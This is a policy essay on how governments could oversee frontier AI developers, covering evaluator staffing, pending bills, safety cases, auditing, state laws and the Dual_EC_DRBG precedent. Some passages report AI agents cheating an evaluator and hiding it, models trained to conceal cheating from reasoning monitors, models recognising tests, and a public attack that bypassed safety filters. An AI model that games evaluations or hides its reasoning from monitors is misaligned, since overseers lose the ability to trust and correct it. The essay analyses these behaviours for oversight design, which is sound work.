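Evaluators have to keep some things secret, such as the questions in a biological weapons test, but they could still publish the type of test, the number of questions, the conditions under which the model took it, the threshold, and whether the model passed. Outside specialists with security clearance could check the rest and say publicly whether they agreed. The centre could have been more open even before June. NDTV noted that it had assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but had revealed little about how it evaluates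 models. Government crash testing is much more open. The road safety agency shares its crash data with the public, though it doesn't have to worry that someone will misuse the data.

### Protecting the staff

Several of these difficulties have familiar remedies, though each has drawbacks. Conflict-of-interest rules are the most developed. American law forbids officials to work on matters that would affect the value of their shares, and ethics rules generally bar new officials from cases involving a former employer for a year. Britain asked Hogarth to sell his personal holdings in companies that build the kind of model his taskforce would examine. Under the American rules, a former Anthropic researcher could usually help write a requirement for all developers once she had dealt with her shares, but she could not test Claude during her first year. A large centre could give that job to someone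 else, but a small one might have to test the model without the person who understood it best.

A fixed term can protect a director from being dismissed over unwelcome findings. Congress could set a term of, say, five years and allow removal only for misconduct, though how far it can restrict the president's power to dismiss officials is legally contested. Fixed terms for ordinary staff can help with recruitment, because researchers may be willing to leave a company or university for two years when they wouldn't leave for good. They also bring recent knowledge with them. But when their terms end, most will look for work in the industry they have been testing.

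Special pay scales would help keep people longer. Congress has let the SEC and several other financial regulators pay more than the ordinary federal scale. No plausible scale would reach $800,000, but Britain's experience suggests it may not have to. Some researchers will accept much lower pay for early access to the models of several rival companies, which no single developer can offer.

Writing the centre into law would make it harder to sideline. It exists by a decision of the Commerce Department, so a secretary can rename it or hand control of it to someone else. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called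 that figure insufficient. He proposed amendments to authorise $100 million, which would exceed the British budget, and to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

Other bills pending at the end of 2026 would build government expertise in different places:

- The American AI Security Act, from Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests.
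- The BRIDGE AI Act would bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, through a pilot programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST write voluntary standards together with AI companies and infrastructure operators, including for protecting models against copying, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. This is closer to the view that developers should help write the requirements.

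Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would go furthest towards ending the government's reliance on voluntary access. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for its ability to help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The bill's protection would therefore depend on how many competent evaluators the government had, since a short-staffed agency facing several releases in one month might not examine them all in time.

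Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI, but it is still unclear what they will propose. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto whatever they pass.

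## The view that developers should have to prove safety to outsiders

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a developer could release a model that the government had failed to examine in time. People who hold the third view would instead require the developer to produce evidence that its model was safe enough, and would bar release until someone outside the company had accepted that evidence.

Supporters of the third view start by conceding that government knows little about AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures and agencies can't gather the detailed, fast-changing information that good AI rules would need, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to long-standing law on matters such as fraud and injury. Supporters of the third view can accept his premise without accepting his conclusion. An official who doesn't know how to make a model safe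 can still say what she wants from it, for example that it should not give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. The company that knows the model would then have to show that the model met this goal.

The burden of proof also changes what a developer gains by keeping quiet. A developer that knows a written exam is flawed because it leaves out web search gains by saying nothing if officials have to find the flaw themselves. If the developer has to prove its claim instead, officials can ask how it knows the result would hold for someone with a search engine, and refuse approval if it has no good answer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the general principle in separate 1981 papers. When sellers can prove the quality of their goods, and buyers assume the worst about anything unproven, all but the worst sellers have a reason to disclose. But this requires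 buyers who can check the proof and are willing to refuse to buy, and a government may find both difficult.

### Making a company manage its own risk

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, describes one way to regulate companies that know more than their regulator. A rule can require a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, or a level of performance, such as a limit on what the chimney emits. A management-based rule instead requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them, follow the plan and keep records. American meat processors, for example, must identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit at each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they kept to it. An inspector can read the plan and check the temperature log without having to design the plant's process.

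Coglianese and Lazer thought this kind of rule suits industries where companies differ too much for one technology to fit them all, and where the regulator can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Developers train their models in different and mostly secret ways, and nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe by waiting to see how often one happens. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the idea to AI. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers, and that regulators should make companies keep watching for problems and adjusting to them.

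There is some evidence that mandatory planning can change what companies do. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states with pollution-planning laws cut their toxic releases more than factories in other states. She could compare them because federal law required factories to report their releases in pounds. There is no comparable unit for the danger from AI, so it would be hard to tell whether a planning law for developers had reduced it.

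A company can also faithfully follow a bad plan. Food inspectors can catch a cooking temperature that is too low because they can look up the temperature that kills salmonella in published research. Officials have no similar reference for checking whether a developer has set its threshold for biological risk too high.

### Safety cases

A safety case addresses this weakness by making the company defend the result as well as the procedure. Britain's Ministry of Defence provides the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and keeps dividing those until each rests on evidence a reviewer can examine.

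For frontier AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument for a model's safety in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. If the developer claims that a model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon, the simplest argument is that the model can't. The developer would have to show that the model fails a harmless stand-in task, that the stand-in is no harder than the real task, and that the testers got the model's best performance. If the model passes the stand-in, the developer has to argue from its safeguards. It would need evidence that experts tried and failed to get past them, that staff would notice a new method of attack in time to block it, and that nobody could steal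 the parameters and run the model without the safeguards.

Writing this down helps even a reviewer who has never trained a model. A virologist can challenge the claim about the stand-in task, and a security specialist can challenge the claim about theft. Arguments that a model would behave well when it could do otherwise are much harder to support, because most of the evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

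Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, although the manufacturer, an independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had all followed a procedure designed to find such faults. The manufacturer's staff who wrote the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe, and the adviser approved their work without checking it properly.

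### Private experts

If government lacks the staff to examine the developers' evidence, it could have private experts do so. The simplest arrangement is an audit, in which an outside firm compares a company's claims and records with some standard.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would devise their own rules and tests and compete on cost and quality, and they could pay the salaries that AI specialists command. Government would check whether each regulator was achieving the required outcomes and take away the licences of those that weren't. Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, and government could prevent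 this only if it could tell whether a cheap regulator was effective or lax.

California came close to trying the idea with SB 813, a bill on AI verifiers. An early draft would have had the attorney general license private bodies for three years at a time, each with its own plan for reducing risk, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These bodies could have certified models and withdrawn the certificates, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut. Another version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply.

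The law California enacted in September 2026 is much weaker. By 2028 a state agency must decide what qualifies a firm as an "independent verification organization". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so rivals may catch one another's self-serving suggestions. But no developer has to hire a verifier, so a developer with a weak case for its model's safety can decline to make one. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but does not have to accept its conclusion.

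### What the laws and the accord require

The state laws that bind developers mostly follow the management-based approach. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill that New York's legislature first passed also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was the clearest statement of a goal that developers would have had to meet, but the amended law dropped it.

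| Law or pact | Who sets the safety standard | Outside check | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | None required | The public sees the framework and a report on each new model; the state gets risk summaries and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer | None required | Much the same as in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer | Yearly audit from 2028, by a firm the developer chooses and pays | The public and the state see a redacted audit report |
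| SB 813 (California) | Verifiers propose methods, and an agency decides who qualifies | Voluntary | The state gets a yearly report on each verifier's methods |
| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors apply recognised industry standards where these exist | Auditors must register from 2029 | The audited company |
| White House accord (2026) | Each company that signed | An auditor the company hires | A committee of the company's board |

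Illinois has gone furthest among the states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The developer must explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased parameters and manages the internal use of its models. But the developer sets its own thresholds, so a company could comply with the law by publishing and following a lenient one.

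The same limit applies to the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first that any state has required. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes. State officials receive the report with the developer's redactions, so they may not see the evidence behind the auditor's findings and may have trouble judging the auditor's work.

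The auditor can't have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of the revenue at which a company becomes subject to the audit, and most companies that train frontier models earn far more than that threshold.

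The definition of an incident leaves gaps too. In Illinois, a developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer in OpenAI's position would probably have to report it only if it fell into that last category. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, so the attack might qualify, but lawyers would have ample room to dispute that.

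The deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Such a deadline does little when a developer fails to recognise an incident, though it allows a developer to be punished for hiding one it has recognised.

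Developers had some influence over this template. Industry lobbyists urged lawmakers to make it a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, since any company would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, but the template they promoted lets developers choose their own thresholds.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers. It bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and bars firms from assigning anyone who worked on the matter for that company in the previous year. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but legislators removed that restriction. The law requires auditors to state any material gaps in their access or evidence,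 which is useful because an audit that found no problems means little if the auditor never saw the relevant test.

A company that failed its outside audit under the White House accord would have broken a promise, but would not have to withdraw a model or show the findings to the government.

### Who judges the proof

The obvious objection to the third view is that somebody still has to decide whether the proof is good enough. Officials who can't judge a test that a developer offers as advice won't be able to judge the same test as proof. If they hire an auditor to judge it for them, they still have to judge the auditor.

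Supporters can reply that checking a result is easier than producing it. This is true of an attack on a cipher, which anyone can confirm by running the program, but less so of a claim that a model is safe. Failed attacks don't establish such a claim, though one successful attack can refute it, so the reviewer's main job is to look for what the developer overlooked. That takes experience of testing models, which few people outside the industry have. As Kwon and Casper described, officials must also know about a model before they can demand evidence on it, which is a problem when the model is used only inside a company.

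A private auditor may also depend on the developer. Even if the developer can't tie this year's fee to the audit's result, it can hire someone else next year. There are so few leading developers that losing one as a client might cost an audit firm a large share of its income.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests how unreliable such audits can be. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that ordinary audits found 7% of factories exceeding the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found 59%. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to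 report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The laws in Illinois and California let the audited company choose its auditor, an arrangement the researchers removed in their experiment. The experiment also relied on people who could repeat the measurement. To copy the experiment, an AI regulator would need evaluators with the same access to the model as the original auditor and enough skill to notice when that auditor had tested the model badly.

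Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer the most detailed replies to these objections. They accept that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and that developers currently have a lot of control over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They propose several protections:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before starting, in either direction.
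- Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a friendly auditor.
- Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the developer's.
- Each finding would list the conditions under which it held, and would lapse if the developer changed the model in a way that broke them.
- A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write standards, subject to government approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation.

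The last proposal copies the board that has overseen American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. One candidate would be adapting the Gujarat arrangement, so that developers pay into a common fund and a public body assigns the auditors.

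These protections would make an auditor more willing to report bad news, but the auditor might still be unable to find it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of models. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

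Some members of the team work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain business if audits became mandatory, but they would also face more supervision. The bigger difficulty is that government would have to approve the standards of the auditor of auditors. This would take far fewer people than testing every model, but they would have to understand AI testing well enough to reject a poor standard.

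Someone must also have the power to act on a bad result. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can generally warn about a model but can't stop it. The same would be true of the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place inside their companies. In Illinois, an auditor who finds a serious deviation can describe it and recommend improvements, but the Act does not give the auditor power to delay a release.

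### Six requirements compared

A standard-setter would have to rely on developers more for some requirements than for others. The table lists six possible requirements, roughly in order of how much private knowledge someone would need to write them.

| Requirement | What the writer must know | Who knows it | How to check without trusting the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Which topics it should cover | Almost anyone who reads the existing frameworks and laws | Look at the website. Finding out whether staff follow the framework takes internal records and interviews |
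| Report incidents by a deadline | What counts as an incident, and how soon a careful company would notice one | Security agencies and firms, developers, past victims | Compare the reports with those of victims and whistleblowers, and inspect samples of the logs |
| Protect model weights to a stated level | Who might steal them, by what means, and which defences work | Intelligence agencies and security firms; the developer knows its own systems | Inspect the site, and hire specialists to attempt a break-in |
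| Test for a named dangerous capability | Which steps defeat an amateur, and how to get a model's best performance | Weapons specialists and scientists for the harm; testing firms, government institutes and developers for the model | Have independent testers run their own unpublished test on a version without safeguards |
| Show that safeguards withstand a stated amount of expert attack | How skilled and persistent real attackers are, and what counts as success | Security researchers, and developers with records of past misuse | Have independent experts attack the product and report their hours, methods and successes |
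| Restrict a training practice | Whether the practice causes harm, and what giving it up would cost | Mainly developers; academics can study parts of the question on open-weight models | Inspect training code and records, and interview staff |

The first requirement is easy to write without the developers because it doesn't specify how safe a model must be. It still has some value, since a company that has published a promise can be caught breaking it.

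Protecting a model's weights (its parameters) is more demanding, but officials could write this requirement with little help from developers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, already provides much of what they would need. It describes 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies. A standard-setter could specify one of these levels. It would need to ask developers what the measures would cost and how far they would slow research, but it could compare their answers with those of security firms and cloud providers.

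A test of a dangerous capability needs a specialist in the harm and a specialist in testing, and both can come from outside the developer. But the model has to come from the developer, which might provide a weaker version or one trained on questions like those in the test. Testers could reduce the first risk by checking that the version they received performs as well as the released product on ordinary tasks, and the second by keeping their questions secret.

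A rule that requires safeguards to withstand a stated amount of attack may need to set that amount far above what real attackers are expected to spend. Suppose experts spend 1,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards and never get through. If successes come at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000r). This falls to 5% when r is about 0.003, so the result can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a rate of three successes per 1,000 hours. At that rate, equally skilled attackers working for a total of 400 hours would have about a 70% chance (1 − e^(−1.2)) of getting through at least once. To bring the upper limit on that chance down to 5%, the experts would have to work for more than 23,000 hours without success.

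Real attacks don't arrive at a constant rate, and attackers learn from one another, so actual security could be better or worse. A good test result can also mislead, as Anthropic found in 2025. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype set of filters without finding a general way around them. Anthropic then put a revised version online for anyone to attack, and within about a week a participant had found one. A standard-setter could learn from such public contests without inside access to the company, and could set the required hours of testing according to how long it thought real attackers would persist.

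The last requirement in the table leaves a standard-setter most dependent on developers. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check this text for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described penalising a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it there. A government might therefore want to forbid developers to train models in this way.

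Officials know about the problem because OpenAI chose to publish it. To write a good rule, they would also need to know whether other kinds of training have the same effect less directly, and how much performance a developer would lose by avoiding them. Only the leading developers can study these questions at full scale. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the finished model may show no sign of the practice. An inspector could search the training code for the forbidden penalty, but she would also have to confirm that the company had trained the model with that code.

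## What it costs to rely on an adviser with an interest

A government that wanted to restrict a training practice would have to take the developers' word for much of what it needed to know. NIST was in a similar position in the early 2000s, when the NSA offered it the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST accepted the NSA's advice about the generator, kept following it when outside researchers objected, and did not tell people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG until 2013.

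### How Dual_EC could hide a secret

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. An attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read whatever they protect, however strong the cipher. Physical sources of randomness are slow, so a computer usually collects a small amount from them, called a seed, and uses a generator to stretch it into a long sequence that should look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

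Dual_EC does this with points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can add two points to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a number s means adding s copies of P together. The product sP is easy to compute, but if s is large, it is practically impossible to work out s from P and sP.

The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two public points, P and Q. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the standard's two official authors, describes the generator's cycle in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*.

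1. Multiply Q by s and convert the result to a number.
2. Drop a few bits of that number (16 out of 256 in the smallest version) and output the rest.
3. Multiply P by s, and use the result as the new s.

Suppose whoever supplied the points picked Q and a secret number a, and set P = aQ. That person can take one output and try all 65,536 possible values of the 16 missing bits. One of them gives the point sQ. Multiplying it by a gives a·sQ = s·aQ = sP, which is the generator's next secret number. That person can confirm the right guess against the next output, and can then predict everything the generator produces until it gets a new seed. Cryptographers call this kind of secret a trapdoor.

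For the points in the standard, a number *a* with this property always exists. The danger depends on whether anyone knows *a*, which nobody can tell by studying *P* and *Q*. A designer can remove the doubt by deriving the points from a published procedure that prevents anyone from choosing *a* beforehand.

### Warnings that NIST did not act on

Dual_EC, the NSA's design for a random number generator, reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry. X9 began work on random number generators in 1998 and added the NSA's design to its draft in 2003. In 2005 NIST started to turn that work into its own publication. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, regard this route as a clever move by the NSA. Few academics belonged to the bodies that first considered the design, partly because membership was expensive, so most of the people likely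 to criticise it did not see it early.

NIST had some hints of trouble from inside the process. In October 2004 its staff asked Cygnacom, a security company, where the points had come from, and learned that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005 members of the X9 group knew that the designer could have kept a trapdoor. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had applied for a patent that described the trapdoor and showed how to prevent it.

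In March 2006, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was slightly biased. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in the Netherlands, soon improved on his result. NIST's deadline for comments had passed, but it was still editing the standard. The bias violated NIST's requirements for such generators, and NIST could have corrected it by dropping more bits from each output. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. Each extra bit dropped would also have doubled the guesses an attacker needed, so the correction would have made the trapdoor impractical. NIST published the standard later that year with the bias uncorrected.

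Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned about the trapdoor itself in August 2007, in a short talk at the CRYPTO conference. After the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired* that November, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

NIST's one concession in the standard was to let companies generate their own points by a verifiably random procedure, but it also advised them to keep the NSA's points to avoid "potentially weak" ones. A company that wanted government certification for its product still had to include the NSA's points. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody generated their own.

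The NSA argued that its points should stay because existing equipment, including the Defense Department's, already used them. Bart Preneel, one of the seven experts who advised NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology in 2014, found this argument very weak. Two devices can communicate using different random number generators, so NIST could have allowed new points without disrupting any existing product. There was little reason to want Dual_EC at all. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen note in *Dual EC* that the generator was much slower than the alternatives and its output was more biased.

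In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within five days NIST advised against using Dual_EC. It dropped the algorithm from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website that collects research on the case. NIST had changed its mind about the NSA as an adviser, although the mathematical case against Dual_EC was the same as it had been in 2007.

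### Why NIST deferred

Edward Felten of Princeton, another of the seven experts, concluded that NIST had failed to exercise independent judgment and had deferred extensively to the NSA. At the time, nobody on NIST's staff had expertise in elliptic curves. The staff were also short of time and concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood best. By 2014 NIST had hired an elliptic-curve specialist.

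NIST had reasons to trust the NSA, which had strengthened the S-boxes of DES and had found and corrected a flaw in an early hash standard before outsiders knew of it. An adviser with that record is hard to doubt, especially for people who know less about the subject.

The lack of a specialist explains only part of the mistake. A NIST employee told Felten and his colleagues that NIST had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" The employee said it should instead have asked whether to standardise any algorithm that might contain one. No elliptic-curve expert could have answered the question NIST asked, because P and Q don't reveal whether anyone knows the value of a. But NIST could have answered the better question, because it knew that a trapdoor was possible and its own standard contained a procedure for generating points without one. Felten suggests that NIST could have held a public "ceremony"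 to choose new points.

Before the "assess and reject" rule existed, cryptographers had already assessed Dual_EC without pay and published their results. NIST kept the algorithm anyway. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, admits that the committee editing the standard ignored or played down outside comments, and that one of its members championed Dual_EC. Outside experts can therefore protect a standard-setter only if someone on its staff is willing to act on their findings, even when a more powerful agency disagrees.

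The seven experts differed on whether the NSA had planted a trapdoor. Felten thought it highly likely and Ron Rivest almost certain, while Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm. None of them could prove it either way, and the NSA sent nobody to their meeting. Felten thought NIST would have been wrong even if the NSA had been honest, because the mere possibility of a trapdoor gave people a reason not to adopt the standard.

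Some of that harm outlasted Dual_EC. In 2000 NIST recommended fifteen elliptic curves for digital signatures, all of which the NSA had generated. The NSA made some of them by picking a starting value, or seed, which a fixed procedure turned into a curve. It could not choose a curve directly this way, but it could try many seeds. If it knew of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it would have needed about a million attempts to find a weak curve. Preneel reports that most experts don't believe the NSA did this, but NIST can't prove them right because it can't say how many seeds the NSA tried.

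A trapdoor can also help people other than its designer. The American manufacturer Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in some of its firewalls with a Q of its own. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q in Juniper's code, and the company did not discover the change until 2015. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2016 that whoever chose the new Q could have decrypted traffic through the firewalls. Other products were harder to attack, according to Project Bullrun, because they revealed less of the generator's output or mixed in other data.

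The experts proposed two kinds of remedy. Rivest wanted more staff, since he counted only "a handful of cryptographers" at NIST, and suggested hiring at least two for each standard, or about 40 to begin with. Ellen Richey of Visa, who was not a cryptographer, borrowed safeguards from corporate conflict-of-interest rules. She suggested that NIST could record a conflicted adviser's participation, disclose which parts of a standard came from that adviser, have someone independent review those parts, and exclude the adviser from final decisions about them. Previously, readers could not easily tell how much the NSA had contributed. Kelsey says that NIST had listed some NSA co-authors, including those on this standard, in the acknowledgements rather than as authors. Applying Richey's safeguards to AI developers would take few resources and would not require officials to match the developers' expertise.

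### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

NIST treated the NSA's aims as if they were its own. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what happens when a decision-maker knows that her adviser wants something different from what she wants. The adviser knows a fact that she must act on, but she can't check what the adviser tells her.

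Their model can describe an official who has to set a safety limit, such as how well an AI system may perform at some dangerous task before the firm that develops it must add safeguards. Let t be the laxest limit that is still safe, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (very strict) and 1 (very lax). Only the firm knows t. The official wants to set the limit at t, because anything laxer is dangerous and anything stricter gives up useful products for no benefit. Her loss is the square of her error, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. The firm wants the limit to be laxer by an amount b, at t + b, and both of them know b.

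With no advice, the official does best to set the limit at 0.5. Her expected loss is then 1/12, or 0.0833.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the firm tells the official a number. If she believed it, the firm would add 0.05 to the true figure. If she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, the firm would add 0.10, and so on. She therefore can't believe an exact figure, but she can believe a range if it is wide enough that lying about it would hurt the firm. In this case the firm can credibly distinguish at most three ranges, and the official sets the limit in the middle of the one it reports.

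| Range the firm reports | Limit the official sets |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If the true figure is 0.10, for example, the firm would like a limit of 0.15. If it reports honestly, the limit will be 0.067, which is 0.083 stricter than it wants. If it claims the figure is in the middle range, the limit will be 0.300, which is 0.15 laxer than even the firm wants. The honest report gets it closer to the limit it wants, so it tells the truth. The boundary between the ranges is at 0.133 because the firm would find the two reports equally attractive if that were the true figure.

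The ranges widen towards the lax end because the firm is tempted to exaggerate in that direction. The official therefore learns least when the firm says that a lax limit is safe. Her overall expected loss is 0.0159, about a fifth of what it would be with no advice.

A larger conflict of interest removes most of this benefit. If b is 0.2, the firm can distinguish only two ranges, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, and the expected loss rises to 0.0608. Once b reaches 0.25, nothing the firm says is credible.

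### Letting the firm decide

The official could also let the firm set the limit itself. The firm would always choose t + b, so the error would be b and the loss b², which is 0.0025 when b is 0.05 and 0.04 when b is 0.2. Both losses are lower than when the firm advises and the official decides. By delegating, she accepts the firm's bias, but the limit then reflects detail that the firm can't credibly convey to her as an adviser.

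Wouter Dessein found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with her own uncertainty. In the example here, delegation also beats deciding in ignorance until b exceeds about 0.289 (where b² = 1/12). Above that, the official should ignore the firm and set the limit at 0.5.

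This result supports leaving the drafting to developers and counts against the view that keeping the final decision with government is always safer. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A firm that faces a veto proposes something the official will accept instead of exactly what it wants, so she learns less from the proposal. The official in his model has no other source of information, so her right to reject proposals is worth little.

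She can still improve on full delegation by letting the firm choose any limit up to a maximum of 1 − b. When b is 0.2, the maximum is 0.8 and the expected loss falls from 0.04 to 0.0293. She can do this without knowing t, but she needs a good idea of b.

### What an independent test changes

Now suppose the official can run her own test, which is right on average but has a standard error of 0.1, so its result is often wrong by that much or more. If she ignores the firm and sets the limit at the test result, her expected loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

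| How the official sets the limit | Expected loss, b = 0.05 | Expected loss, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with no advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Asks the firm, then decides | 0.0159 | 0.0608 |
| Lets the firm decide | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Lets the firm decide, up to a maximum of 1 − b | 0.0023 | 0.0293 |
| Follows her own test, with a standard error of 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Learns only whether t is above or below 0.5, then asks the firm | 0.0077 | 0.0208 |

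The noisy test beats the firm's advice in both columns. It also beats delegation whenever its standard error is smaller than b, the gap between the firm's interests and the official's. She needs only that much accuracy in measuring t, even though the firm knows more.

The last row of the table describes a much cruder test, which reliably shows only which half of the scale t is in. When b is 0.05, adding this test halves the loss from asking the firm, because the firm can no longer pretend that a value in the lower half belongs in the upper half, and it can still credibly distinguish two ranges within each half. When b is 0.2, the firm can add nothing credible, but the official's loss with the test alone is about half the loss from letting the firm decide.

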